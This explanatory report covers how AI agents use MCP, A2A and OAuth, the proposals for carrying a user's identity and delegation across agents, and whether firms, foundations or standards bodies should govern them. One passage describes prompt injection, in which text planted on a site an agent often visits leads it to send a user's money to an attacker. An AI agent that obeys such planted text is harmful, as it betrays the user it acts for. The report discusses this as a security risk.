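# Who should set protocols and identity standards for AI agents: firms, governments or open bodies?

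## What agent protocols and identity standards do

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions in outside systems, such as buying goods or editing files. Most of those systems belong to someone else, so the agent and the system need a protocol, a shared set of rules for exchanging messages. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024, and agents use it to reach tools and data. Google followed in April 2025 with Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets one agent find another and hand it a task. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) now hosts both. It is a non-profit within the Linux Foundation, and its member companies fund it.

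The airline, bank or shop an agent deals with also needs to know whom the agent is acting for and whether that person gave it the authority to do so. Ordinary software usually handles this with OAuth, the internet standard that lets a user authorise software to act on their account without sharing their password. Delegation means that a person or organisation gives an agent limited authority to act for them. Agents complicate this because they pass work on, so delegation can happen several times in a row before anyone buys anything.

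Suppose a user tells an assistant to book a return flight from Boston to Lisbon for no more than $900. The assistant passes the job over A2A to a travel agency's AI agent, which then calls an airline's booking tool over MCP.

### From the assistant to the travel agency

The current version of A2A, v1.0, dates from March 2026. Ghumare's *A2A v1.0 Builder's Guide Part 1* (2026) reduces it to four objects: an agent card, a task, a message and an artifact.

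The first step is the card, a small file that the agency publishes at a fixed path on its own web domain. A2A software checks there first, though a client can also get cards from a registry. The file gives the agent's name, its skills, the addresses where it accepts requests and the kind of login it requires. Each skill can include sample requests ("find a flight under a price limit"), which the model inside the assistant uses to decide whether the agent suits the job. The addresses are listed in order of preference, one for each technical format the agency supports, and the assistant uses the first one whose format it also supports.

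Everything on the card is the agency's own description of its agent. Version 1.0 includes a procedure for checking a signature on the card, according to *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0*. A valid signature shows that the file came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has altered it since, but it doesn't show that the agency is good at booking flights.

Next the assistant sends its request in a message, which can hold text, files, links or structured data. The agency's server opens a task with an ID, a history and a state such as "submitted", "working" or "completed". The assistant can keep a connection open to receive updates, or check back later with the task ID. When the work is done, the task contains an artifact, in this case the ticket. The second part of Ghumare's guide, the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0* (2026), prints a complete request that a developer could type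 by hand, with one sentence of instructions, a message ID, a version number and an access token.

A2A treats the other agent as opaque. The assistant gets a card, a task ID and a series of states, but cannot see the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. Competing companies can therefore connect their agents without revealing how those agents work. But the assistant also never learns which airline system the agency's agent will call, or whose credentials it will present there.

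### From the travel agency to the airline

The agency's agent includes software called a Model Context Protocol (MCP) client, and the airline runs an MCP server. Under the protocol's *Tools* (2026) specification, part of the version released on 28 July 2026, the client first requests a list of tools. The server returns each tool's name, a description in plain language and a schema, which is a formal list of the inputs the tool needs. The airline's list might contain one tool for searching flights and another for booking them. The language model picks a tool, and the client sends a call with the tool's name and inputs such as the route, dates and passenger. The server runs the tool and returns the result.

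Sometimes the airline needs more information, such as a seat choice or the customer's acknowledgement that the fare is non-refundable. The server then returns an "input required" result with its questions, and the client repeats the original call with the answers attached.

Earlier versions of MCP kept a session open between client and server across calls. The July release dropped sessions so that any of an airline's servers can handle any request (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If the airline wants to hold a fare for twenty minutes, its tool returns a reference number, which the agent includes in its next call. The reference only identifies the held fare, so under the specification's guidance the server should check the caller's authority each time someone uses it.

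The same document recommends that a human always be able to refuse a tool call. That works well when one person uses one assistant. But in the trip example, the MCP client belongs to the travel agency, so the confirmation prompt appears on the agency's side. The traveller sees it only if the agency's agent sends the question back over A2A.

### What an OAuth token proves

Authorization is optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), but an airline that takes payment will want it. The protocol's *Authorization* (2026) specification builds on OAuth. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) explains the procedure using a desktop assistant that fetches a document from a company's file store. The procedure works as follows for the airline.

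The agency's client first calls the airline's server without credentials. The server rejects the call and points the client to a file listing the authorization servers the airline trusts. An authorization server checks logins and issues tokens. The client opens the account holder's browser at that server's login page, where the account holder signs in and approves a limited set of permissions, known as scopes. The browser returns a one-time code to the client, which exchanges it for an access token and attaches that token to every later call.

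Most of the security comes from two details. Before the login, the client generates a random secret and sends only a scrambled version of it. The client must present the original secret to redeem the code, so a thief who intercepts only the code can't redeem it. The client also names the airline's server in its request, and the authorization server writes that name into the token, so no other server should accept it. The July release tightened several such checks, including the check on which authorization server sent a reply. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, judges that these changes apply long-established OAuth practice and add no new concepts.

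A valid token therefore proves only that an authorization server the airline trusts granted these scopes for use at this server, and that the grant has not expired. It does not prove that the right party holds it, and because a thief could use it, the specification recommends short lifetimes. It also does not prove that the account holder wanted this particular flight. Dissanayaka points out that OAuth records consent once, when the person clicks "approve", and that the agent may act on that consent hundreds of calls later in ways the person never pictured.

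MCP and A2A both specify part of what happens when an agent needs authority it does not have. An MCP server should answer a call that exceeds the agent's permissions with an error naming the missing scope, and the client can then request a token with wider scope. A2A v1.0 has a task state for work that is waiting on authorization. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from an open-source project for agent infrastructure, therefore goes too far in its broader claim that neither protocol specifies what happens in this situation. The harder problem is determining whether the person at the start of the chain would have agreed to the wider permission, and OAuth does not help with that.

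### Where the traveller drops out

The walk-through above left open who the "account holder" is. It could be the traveller, through a frequent-flyer account. In that case the airline's login page has to reach a person two handovers away, through an agency that may have no way to open that person's browser. Or it could be the agency, which has a trade account and lets its software act on the agency's own behalf. MCP permits this, and it is much easier to build. The chain then looks like this:

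| Step | Credentials the receiver checks | Whom the receiver can identify |
|---|---|---|
| User to assistant | The user's login | The user |
| Assistant to travel agency (A2A) | A token for the assistant's company | The assistant's company |
| Travel agency to airline (MCP) | A token for the agency | The agency |

The airline needs the passenger's name to issue a ticket, but it receives that name as text an agent typed into a field, which doesn't prove that the passenger authorised the purchase. Other fields can be mistaken for proof of identity. Under *Key Changes* (2026) of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), client software should include its own name and version in each request, but these only label the program. MCP also standardises trace identifiers, which can follow a call from a host application through to downstream systems. These identifiers grant no authority, but engineers can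 use them to reconstruct what went wrong if each company along the way records them.

The MCP rules do not let an agent pass on the user's identity by forwarding the user's token to the next agent. A client may send a server only tokens issued by that server's own authorization server. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also requires a server that calls another system to get a separate token for that call. These rules guard against an old security problem, the "confused deputy", in which a program uses a caller's authority to do something the caller could not have authorised. If travel agencies could replay the assistant's token at an airline, a dishonest agency could also replay it at any other service willing to accept it. Separate credentials at each handover prevent this, but the user's identity is lost unless somebody builds another way to carry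 it.

Trent (2026), in *Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not*, identifies an A2A handover followed by an MCP call as the point where a service account usually replaces the user's identity. Service accounts tend to have wide permissions. In Trent's example, an agent can export 50,000 customer records because its service account can, regardless of what the person asking is allowed to see. Trent gives no figures for how often this replacement happens, so "usually" is a practitioner's judgement.

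*What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (Agentic AI Foundation, August 2026), by Rachel Neriya Schifter, describes an identity problem at Eon, a cloud data platform. Eon built an assistant that answers questions about a customer's business data. About twenty specialist agents run inside one service, but three had to run separately, and Eon connected those through A2A. The right answer depends on who is asking, because teams and regions can define terms such as "active customer" differently. A2A did not carry the identity of the person asking, so the remote agent would have answered every question as if a generic service had sent it.

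Version 0.3 of A2A, which Eon still runs, has no dedicated field for the identity of the user making a request. Eon's engineers therefore put it in the context ID, a field that A2A uses to group related messages. The remote agent extracts the identity and reads the data catalogue with that user's own token. Schifter acknowledges that this works because Eon controls both the client and the remote agent, and warns that v1.0 discourages clients from creating their own context IDs unless they know how the server will treat them. Schifter finds the same gap in v1.0, which lets an agent request a user's permission during a task but has no dedicated place to state who is asking.

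This is one company's experience, and Eon would choose A2A again. But the workaround shows that the trip problem is far from solved, because an airline has no reason to believe an unsigned string from an agency about a third company's customer.

### Three proposals for carrying identity

OpenAI staff described the problem before either protocol existed. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, Shavit, Agarwal, Brundage and colleagues (2023) listed "attributability" among seven practices for keeping agents safe and accountable. They reasoned that where nobody can prevent a harm at its source, the likelihood of tracing it to a user may still deter it. They suggested giving each running agent a unique identifier, much like a business registration, with information about the user behind it. Identification could stay optional in general, to protect anonymity, but a counterparty in a high-stakes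 transaction such as a payment could require it. The paper discussed the idea in only a few paragraphs and did not include a technical design.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) splits the idea into three parts. **Identity binding** links an agent or its actions to a legal person, who need not be publicly named. It works by authenticating the person or company and then attaching that identity to the agent. The paper compares this to a car's licence plate, which lets the authorities find the driver without showing a name to everyone on the road. In the trip example, a trusted intermediary could hold the traveller's identity and release it to the airline only in a fraud case, or it could confirm only that a real person is behind the booking.

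**Certification** covers claims about the agent itself: which tools it can reach, how much it may do without human approval, and how it handles sensitive information. The infrastructure has to let an issuer make such a claim and revoke it once it stops being true, and let the airline verify it. Some claims are much easier to check than others. An auditor can establish which tools an agent has, but nobody can yet usefully guarantee that it will never break a safety rule.

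An **agent ID** is a unique identifier for one running agent, and can carry further information such as certificates. It identifies a running agent rather than a model or product because thousands of users may run the same model through the same product, and only one of them may be committing fraud. Chan and colleagues explain that OAuth tokens cannot do this job because each token belongs to a single service, so it cannot connect what an agent did at the airline with what it did at a hotel. A token also cannot link a helper agent to the agent that created it. If the agency's agent starts five helpers to search five airlines, an ID could link all five to the agency's agent.

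South, Marro, Hardjono and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, a paper led from MIT, offer something closer to a blueprint. They extend OAuth and OpenID Connect, the layer on top of OAuth by which a service learns who has logged in. Their design has three tokens:

- The user ID token already exists in OpenID Connect. An identity provider, such as the company that runs the user's email account, vouches for who the user is.
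- The agent ID token identifies the agent and describes it, including its capabilities and limits.
- The delegation token ties the other two together. It records that this user has authorised this agent, for what purposes and for how long, and it carries a signature that a third party can check.

For the trip, the delegation token would record that the user lets this assistant buy one return flight from Boston to Lisbon, for at most $900, before the end of the week. The travel agency would check the three tokens before accepting the task. An ordinary OAuth scope such as "book flights" does not include a price limit. South and colleagues also propose a way to turn instructions in everyday language into access rules that a machine can enforce and an auditor can read.

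The second handover needs a further delegation, because a token that names the assistant does not cover the agency's agent. The assistant would have to issue this delegation, no broader than the one it received, and the airline would have to receive the whole chain. The airline could then refuse a $1,400 fare and, in a dispute, show that a particular user authorised a particular assistant, which engaged a particular agency. The agency's agent could still choose a bad flight at an authorised price, such as $899.

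Every version of the idea has drawbacks, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge those of their own proposals. Identity binding requires somebody to collect and store information about users, which a security failure can expose. Even the threat of losing anonymity can endanger people, discourage whistleblowers and make others less willing to voice unusual ideas, so they doubt that binding suits every use of agents. Thieves can also steal agent IDs. If a service logs activity by ID and the log leaks, attackers can identify which agents and users are worth attacking. They can also learn which websites a valuable agent visits often and plant a prompt injection there, meaning hidden text that the agent's model treats as an instruction. An agent with access to a bank account could then send money to the attacker.

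### Who could set the rules

Chan and colleagues note that an agent ID is useful only if other parties recognise it. If every assistant company invents its own, the airline must again trust identifiers it cannot verify. Someone therefore has to set a common form. It could be the firms that build agents, as Anthropic did with MCP and Google with A2A, or governments, or open bodies. Open bodies come in two kinds. Some are industry foundations, such as the AAIF. Others are standards bodies, such as the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develop specifications under published rules for participation and review.

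"Setting" a standard can involve at least four jobs, and the same candidate need not do them all. The first is writing the specification, which for a delegation token means choosing its fields and who may sign it. The second is maintaining it, which includes deciding when a better design justifies breaking existing software, as MCP's maintainers did in July 2026. The third is certifying that a given agent or product meets it. Finally, somebody may require it, so that an agent without a valid delegation cannot buy the ticket. A government can do that by law, and a large airline or booking platform can do it through its terms of use.

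## The case for letting firms lead, and the move to industry foundations

Both protocols in the trip example began inside companies. One argument for letting firms lead is that the people who build agents are the first to notice what is missing. In the Agentic AI Foundation's launch announcement (2025), Mike Krieger, Anthropic's chief product officer, recalled that the company originally built MCP for its own staff, who needed it in their work.

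Firms also have users, which a standards committee does not. An airline gains nothing from adopting a protocol that no customer's assistant supports. By December 2025, ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all supported MCP, according to Model Context Protocol (2025), the project's own account of its first year. An airline that built one MCP server could therefore reach the customers of Anthropic's biggest competitors as well as Anthropic's own.

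Another argument for industry-led protocols is speed. When MCP's maintainers dropped sessions in July 2026, cloud platforms, tool vendors and the maintainers of MCP's software kits supported the new version within days, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's blog. The foundation hosts MCP, so it is describing its own project, and a vendor can support a new version long before its customers move to it. Still, a standards committee usually takes much longer to make a change of that size.

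But firms can ship different protocols just as quickly. Branscombe (2026), in *The protocol proliferation problem*, lists many agent protocols, including three unrelated ones that share the initials ACP: IBM's for messages between agents, another that connects coding agents to editors, and OpenAI and Stripe's for shopping. David Mooter, an analyst at Forrester, described the proliferation to Branscombe as a "land grab". In summer 2026 Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face staff added Agentic Resource Discovery, a specification for how agents find services. Branscombe points out that whoever controls how agents find services also influences which services are easy to find. Much of the travel agency's business in the example depends on being easy to find, and the engineers' expertise does not make their employers neutral about which services agents find.

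### From company projects to a shared host

Anthropic published MCP in November 2024. In July 2025 the project adopted a written procedure for changes, set out in Model Context Protocol (2025). Anyone can submit a proposal in public, and maintainers review it and decide whether to sponsor it. On 9 December 2025 Anthropic donated MCP to the AAIF, which it had co-founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents, and Block contributed goose, an agent framework. The eight founding platinum members, the highest tier, were Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

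Google gave up control of A2A much sooner. It launched the protocol on 9 April 2025 with more than 50 partners and handed it to the Linux Foundation that June, according to Rijo's *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (2026). A2A reached version 1.0 there and moved to the AAIF in August 2026.

OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all adopted MCP while it still belonged to Anthropic, which weakens one common argument for foundations, that competitors won't adopt a protocol while a rival owns it. A foundation can offer these firms some assurance about how the protocol will be run after they have built products on it and leaving has become expensive.

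Some developers thought the donation came too early. InfoQ's *OpenAI and Anthropic Donate AGENTS.md and Model Context Protocol* quotes a Hacker News commenter who objected that MCP was barely a year old, still turbulent and unproven, whereas Kubernetes, the widely used system for running software across many servers, had proved itself before it anchored a foundation. The commenter was right about the turbulence. Less than eight months later, the maintainers made the largest change to the protocol since its launch. The foundation did not prevent that change, although the usual worry about handing young software to an institution is that it will.

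### How many organisations use them

The A2A Protocol maintainers' *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations support the protocol and that Google, AWS and Microsoft have built it into their cloud platforms. It also lists ServiceNow, Salesforce, Atlassian and SAP as users. Dubach's *MCP vs A2A in 2026* dates the figure of 150 to July 2025, so either the count barely grew in the following year or nobody updated it.

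A picture caption in Rijo's November 2026 article on the trade site PPC Land gives a much less favorable figure: "only 5 of 22 AI firms use it". The caption does not name the 22 firms or define "use", so it deserves little weight by itself. It and the project's figure could also both be true, since a company can lend its name to a protocol without using it, and a cloud platform can offer a feature that few of its customers switch on. Rijo gives a more concrete example from advertising, where the reference agents of IAB Tech Lab, the industry's technical body, use MCP as their main route and A2A for conversational queries.

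In December 2025 the MCP project reported over 97 million monthly downloads of its software kits and 10,000 active servers, but both figures have problems. Automated build systems fetch the same package repeatedly, so downloads are a poor measure of the number of users. The server count is also out of date. *跨系統AI時代來臨 科技巨頭力推A2UI與PAP開放標準* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report from late November 2026, still gives it as more than 10,000.

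Figures from individual companies are more informative. At MCP's developer conferences, Uber described running 60,000 agent tasks a week with the protocol, and Duolingo described an internal assistant with 250 weekly users, about 30% of the company. Companies that volunteer to speak are probably not typical, but their staff are plainly using MCP for daily work, so its adoption goes beyond press releases. There is less public evidence of A2A's adoption.

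### Who pays and who decides

The Agentic AI Foundation charges for membership in tiers, and the tier largely settles who sits on its governing board.

| Tier | Dues for a company already in the Linux Foundation | Place on the governing board |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum (limit of eight) | $350,000 | A guaranteed seat for each member |
| Gold | $200,000 | One shared seat, filled by election |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on staff numbers | None listed |
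| Associate (approved non-profits, universities and public bodies) | Free | None, and no vote |

All eight platinum places are taken. David Nalley of AWS has chaired the board since February 2026, and a Shopify executive holds the gold seat. In *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, Nalley (2026) describes a technical committee on which only platinum members have representatives, one each. The committee sets the requirements for new projects and reviews applications. Anyone may watch its meetings, and members of every tier may join the working groups, one of which deals with identity and trust.

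The foundation grew from 146 members in February 2026 to 305 by October (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). The newest gold members include the Royal Bank of Canada, Ant Group and the Gates Foundation. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, joined as an associate, so it can take part in discussions but not vote. Despite this growth, the platinum members still hold eight board seats, while all the gold members share one. No single firm can outvote the rest of the board, but the eight platinum members can if they vote together, and six of them sell AI models or cloud services.

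The board handles the budget, investments, recruitment and the admission of new projects, but each project keeps control of its own technical direction, including its specification. MCP's maintainers wrote in December 2025 that "little changes" for MCP as a result of the donation.

So it matters more who the maintainers are. Under the Model Context Protocol's governance document, two lead maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, can veto any decision and appoint or remove core maintainers. The core maintainers steer the specification, and there are currently six besides the leads. Seats have no term limit and belong to individuals. The protocol's original governance proposal said individual membership would put the protocol's integrity ahead of corporate interests and prevent capture by any single organisation.

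The rule has not spread the seats very widely across employers. Nalley identifies Soria Parra and the core maintainer Paul Carleton as Anthropic staff, and Model Context Protocol's *January MCP Core Maintainer Update* does the same for Peter Alexander. Builder Daily's *MCP expands maintainer team* (2026) says Delimarsky works there too, but it is an anonymous news digest and so a weaker source. If the digest is right, Anthropic employs both of the people with a veto and four of the eight who steer the protocol. The others include Nick Cooper of OpenAI and, by the digest's account, Clare Liguori of AWS. Because seats belong to people, Anthropic cannot reclaim one when an employee leaves, but the rule does not stop a single employer from accumulating them.

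The leads face some limits. Amending the governance rules takes a two-thirds vote of the core maintainers, which currently requires at least two votes from outside the Anthropic group. It also needs approval from LF Projects, the Linux Foundation entity that houses MCP. But only a lead maintainer can propose an amendment, so the others cannot start the process of removing the veto. The leads could also change who votes, since they choose the core maintainers. Soria Parra wrote the first version of the rules on succession and amendments four days before the donation. *Governance Succession and Amendment Procedures* (Soria Parra, 2025) lists Soria Parra as both the proposal's author and its sponsor.

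The licence probably restrains the leads more than the voting rules do. It lets anyone copy the specification and develop it separately. OpenAI, Google or Microsoft could credibly threaten to do so, because each controls assistants with enormous numbers of users and could switch them to a different version. A travel agency lacks that leverage and would have to follow whichever version the big assistants adopted. The foundation offers it a $5,000 membership and a place in a working group.

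On 26 January 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic released MCP Apps, an extension that lets a tool return charts, forms and other interactive elements inside a chat. Nalley cites this as an achievement of the foundation, saying that MCP's move to neutral governance made the collaboration possible. Nalley may be right, but the two companies might well have worked together without the AAIF. The release came only seven weeks after the donation and built on two existing projects, one of them OpenAI's, and OpenAI had been an early adopter of MCP.

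The donation made it hard for Anthropic to take MCP back, but it has so far done much less to reduce Anthropic employees' control over decisions about the specification.

### Security came after the users

MCP already had thousands of servers while its authorization rules were still being fixed, as Nalley acknowledged in a February 2026 update. In ordinary OAuth, a developer registers an application with a service in advance, so the service can identify it when a login request arrives. MCP was designed to let a client connect to a server it has never used before. Without the earlier registration, an attacker can more easily trick a user into granting access to the wrong program. Carleton had explained the problem at an MCP conference in October 2025, two months before the donation, so the maintainers knew about it at the time of the move.

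Nalley lists the remedies then in progress. One replaces advance registration with a file that the client's maker publishes at a web address it controls. The login server can read the file before showing the user a request. The arrangement ties the client to a domain, though the domain's owner may still be dishonest. Work was also under way on registries of trusted software and tests of whether products follow the rules. The July 2026 release then tightened the authorization checks and introduced a formal policy for retiring old features. A better specification protects users only once server operators install it, and those operators are thousands of separate organisations.

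Moving a protocol to a foundation does not seem to improve its identity rules by itself. Changing MCP's host made little difference to this weakness. The same group of maintainers diagnosed it under Anthropic and worked on it under the AAIF. A2A had been with the Linux Foundation for about nine months when version 1.0 came out, and Eon's engineers still found no dedicated place in that version for the identity of the person making the request.

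Firm leadership is partly to blame because of the firms' incentives. Each new MCP server immediately made assistants more useful, which benefited the companies selling them. The harm from weak authorization came later and fell mostly on users and server operators. A body that required a security review before publication might have caught the registration problem earlier. But it might also have published a sound protocol that no assistant supported, which the firms' defenders would say is the more common way for a standard to fail.

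Even with its login rules repaired, MCP leaves open the larger question of who is entitled to make a connection. Kevin Paige, the security chief of C1.ai, argues that A2A has the same gap in CBINEWS's *只有MCP和A2A，撑不起10万级AI智能体群* (2026), a Chinese trade article. He compares the two protocols, which connect agents to tools and to one another, to dial tones.

### Proving permission to a shop or an employer

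Firms have competed hardest to set the standards for payments. Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025 as a framework that works with any means of payment. OpenAI and Stripe wrote the Agentic Commerce Protocol, Visa has a Trusted Agent Protocol, and Mastercard has a framework called Verifiable Intent as well as a purchasing service for agents. Not all of these compete with one another. A post on the AAIF's blog divides a purchase into discovery, authorization, payment and fulfilment, and places AP2, A2A and others at different stages, so a shop may need several of them for one sale.

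The proof a shop needs is easier to specify. Andrew Shikiar is chief executive of the FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind passkeys, which replace passwords with cryptographic keys. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), he sets three requirements. The agent must carry lasting proof of what it is and who deployed it. Each transaction must fall within limits set by a human. Every action must be traceable to a real person who can withdraw the authority. A valid card number meets none of these requirements. For the flight to Lisbon, the airline would need to be able to check that the traveller had not cancelled the instruction an hour earlier.

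Shikiar thinks no single company can vouch for the other side of every transaction, or should try to. As the head of an alliance that develops shared authentication standards, Shikiar could be expected to say so, but the card industry's record supports the argument. Magnetic-stripe cards had no security for individual transactions, and the industry adopted chips only after fraud had become very expensive. Shikiar counts AP2 and Verifiable Intent as real contributions to a common standard, so the position still allows firms to write the first drafts. It also allows a role for governments, since one of the precedents Shikiar cites is Strong Customer Authentication, the set of checks on electronic payments that European law requires.

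In October 2026, Meta and the start-up Sierra released a draft of a broader scheme, the Personal Agent Protocol, which covers how a person's agent proves its identity to outside websites and obtains permission to act there. 葉 reports that Christopher Daden, chief AI officer at Criteria Corp, called it the first concrete mechanism for stating who appointed an agent and what it may do. But South and colleagues had described a delegation token with the same purpose in 2025. Meta, however, can put its version in front of a vast number of users. The draft is only at version 0.1, and experts in the same report advise companies to check how far vendors such as Salesforce and ServiceNow actually support a new standard before relying on it. Their advice matches the firms' own argument that a protocol's value depends on its adopters.

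The problem is easier to manage inside a single company. MCP and A2A specify how an agent presents credentials, but the employer decides which agents exist, what each may access and which others it may contact. In the CBINEWS article, Andrew Hartnett, chief technology officer of the password-manager company Bitwarden, recommends that employers treat any agent with access to sensitive systems as a privileged account, give it only the permissions it needs and have a human check risky actions.

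An MCP arrangement called enterprise-managed authorization now helps with this. The employer controls centrally which outside software its agents may use, so employees no longer approve each connection themselves. Keycloak, an open-source login server, and agentgateway, an AAIF-hosted project, have both implemented it, so an employer is not tied to one supplier's identity system. It works because an employer is entitled to decide for its staff, but no one has the same authority over a traveller, a travel agency and an airline together.

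## The case for standards bodies and decentralised identity

The airline, the travel agency and the assistant's maker would each rather not depend on a rival's identity system. The web dealt with this problem through shared specifications from the IETF and W3C, which let browsers and websites from competing companies work together. MCP's login rules also build on an IETF standard, OAuth.

Supporters of standards bodies also argue that open review catches privacy and security faults that a sponsor might overlook. At an IETF meeting in July 2026, Cullen Jennings of Cisco warned that some uses of agents may not be solvable with reasonable security today, and said the IETF's rigour on security was a reason to do the work there.

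### Who may take part

The IETF has no membership. People take part as individuals, mostly on public mailing lists, and the IETF publishes its finished standards free of charge. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, so a document on the IETF's website may be just one engineer's idea unless a working group has adopted it. Groups decide by "rough consensus", which means the chairs judge whether the group has dealt with the serious objections, rather than simply counting votes. A steering group reviews the result before publication.

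Representatives of W3C's dues-paying member organisations do most of the work in its working groups. Before a specification becomes a W3C standard, its editors must put it through public review, including for privacy and security, and show that it works in real software. Anyone can join W3C's community groups for free, but these groups' reports are not W3C standards. One of these groups works on agent protocols. Another, the Credentials Community Group, spent much of a meeting in April 2026 on a proposal for agent identity and also banned bots from its mailing list, according to the minutes in W3C's *CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* (2026).

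Joining an IETF mailing list costs nothing, unlike a guaranteed seat on the AAIF's board. But following the work takes a lot of staff time, which large companies can spare more easily than a business like the travel agency. The people who presented the IETF's main proposal on agent communication in July came from Nokia, China Mobile, Huawei, Cisco and Alibaba.

### Adopted work and proposals

The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, published the white paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI* in October 2025. The paper concludes that existing standards can handle an agent working for one user within one organisation's systems. The standards are much less suited to an agent that crosses between organisations, works for long periods without its user, or hands part of the job to another agent. The Lisbon booking involves at least two of these conditions.

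The IETF's OAuth group has been working on a narrower weakness, which is that a thief can easily use a stolen token. An existing standard, DPoP, ties the token to a cryptographic key, so the software must also prove it holds the key. The identity consultant Flanagan (2026) reports in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that the group discussed another way to do this in September 2026, using signed web requests. Either method would prevent a thief who copied the travel agency's token from using it at the airline, but the airline would still need another way to identify the traveller.

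Flanagan warns readers not to mistake discussion in the group for adoption. The same caution applies to most of the IETF's work on agents:

| Work | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| DPoP | Tying an OAuth token to a key | Published standard |
| Web Bot Auth | Signed requests from automated visitors to websites | Working group, specification in progress |
| AIPREF | Publishers' preferences about AI use of their content | Working group, specification in progress |
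| Signed requests for OAuth tokens | An alternative to DPoP | Individual draft, discussed September 2026 |
| AGENTPROTO | Keeping track of a task across several agents | Proposed group, session July 2026 |
| AUDIT | Tracing delegation and actions across services | Proposed group, session November 2026 |

AGENTPROTO is the most ambitious of these. Its supporters want a shared layer beneath MCP and A2A that tracks a task as it moves between companies. In one of their examples, a user says of a business trip "cancel the hotel, keep the flight", and the cancellation has to reach the right companies without affecting the others. The IETF's draft *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) record a show of hands on 23 July. Participants favoured forming a working group by 154 to 51, but rejected the proposed scope by 124 to 38. The results were not binding, and the chairs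 took both questions to the mailing list.

A less prominent result in the same minutes is more worrying for the proposal. Of those polled, 137 were willing to write or review documents, but only 42 said they would implement the protocols. One participant asked why the MCP and A2A communities, which already manage context at scale, would rebuild their software on a new IETF layer. Five days later, MCP released the version that dropped sessions. The two groups were at least in contact, since someone from MCP had already suggested changes to the IETF group's charter.

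### Slowness and overlap

The dates support the complaint that standards bodies are slow. According to the IETF blog, Jonathan Rosenberg and a colleague held a side meeting on agent communication in Montreal in November 2025, with a first draft of a charter. Eight months later, participants still disagreed about the scope. During those eight months, Anthropic donated MCP, A2A reached version 1.0, and MCP's maintainers rewrote much of their protocol.

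AUDIT has had a similar year. In May, its organiser, Kühlewind (2026), asked for a session in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, but the request was turned down on 6 July. AUDIT got a session at the IETF's San Francisco meeting in November, though the IETF agenda still described it as "not a working group meeting" and ruled out presentations of solutions. Participants spent the hour and a half on use cases, privacy and what a future group should cover.

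Some IETF participants would accept a later start. In July Stephen Farrell worried that the authorization information agents pass to each other is very complicated, and that nobody had shown how to handle it safely. He suggested waiting for others to produce a proof of concept, then deciding which gaps to fill. That would leave the first version to firms, as happened with MCP. But delay would probably do less damage in identity than in tool use, because the firms' protocols already rely on OAuth and can incorporate improvements to it.

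The other complaint is that too many groups are doing the same work. When Kühlewind's proposal circulated in May, Thomas Fossati saw "quite a lot of overlap" with the OAuth group and with WIMSE, which works on identity for running software (IETF mailing-list thread, *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*). The IETF had already held a session in March to sort out its competing agent proposals and compare them with work at W3C and the Linux Foundation.

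However, Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, found less direct duplication between the two bodies than one might expect. AIPREF and Web Bot Auth, for instance, sound alike, but AIPREF only lets a publisher state how AI systems may use its content. It doesn't enforce those preferences or check who is visiting, which is what Web Bot Auth deals with. Some of the confusion is only about names. The ATP group that met in San Francisco works on "Authenticated Transfer", which is not an agent protocol. Flanagan's finding eases concerns about overlap between the IETF and W3C, but it doesn't settle whether AGENTPROTO would duplicate what MCP and A2A already do.

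### How Web Bot Auth works

Many agents never use MCP at all. They open ordinary web pages, as a person would, and the site has to guess what is visiting. Browsers and bots send a short label called a user-agent string, but any program can send any label. Web Bot Auth replaces the label with a signature. If the traveller's assistant visited the airline's website directly, the process would go like this:

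1. The assistant's maker creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a fixed address on its own web domain.
2. The assistant adds a signature to its request, made with the private key. The signature covers the airline's domain name and an expiry time, and the request also states where to find the public key.
3. The airline's site fetches the public key, or uses a copy it has saved, and checks the signature.
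4. The site then applies its own rules. It might let the agent in, limit how many pages it can open, charge it or block it.

A valid signature proves that someone with the maker's private key signed a recent request to this airline. The signature includes the airline's domain, so a thief could not reuse it at a hotel.

The airline still doesn't know who the traveller is, because thousands of customers may use an assistant that signs with the same key. It also doesn't know whether the traveller wanted the flight. A signature doesn't show that the agent will behave well either, but the airline can now link bad behaviour to a particular company and block that company's agents.

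Despite these limits, Web Bot Auth is used more than other identity projects. *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack* (Edwards, 2026) compared software downloads and development activity as of 19 November 2026, and found that Web Bot Auth had the most downloads of the identity projects. Downloads are a rough measure, as with MCP, but Edwards runs a company that builds decentralised identity systems, so had no commercial reason to favour this result. Edwards also considers identity and delegation the least settled part of agent technology, with many competing approaches and no clear winner.

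### Cloudflare's two roles

Cloudflare engineers helped to write Web Bot Auth. The company also filters traffic for roughly a fifth of all websites, and in July 2025 it began blocking AI crawlers by default on newly added sites. Web Bot Auth is therefore a good test of whether an open standard stays neutral once companies start using it.

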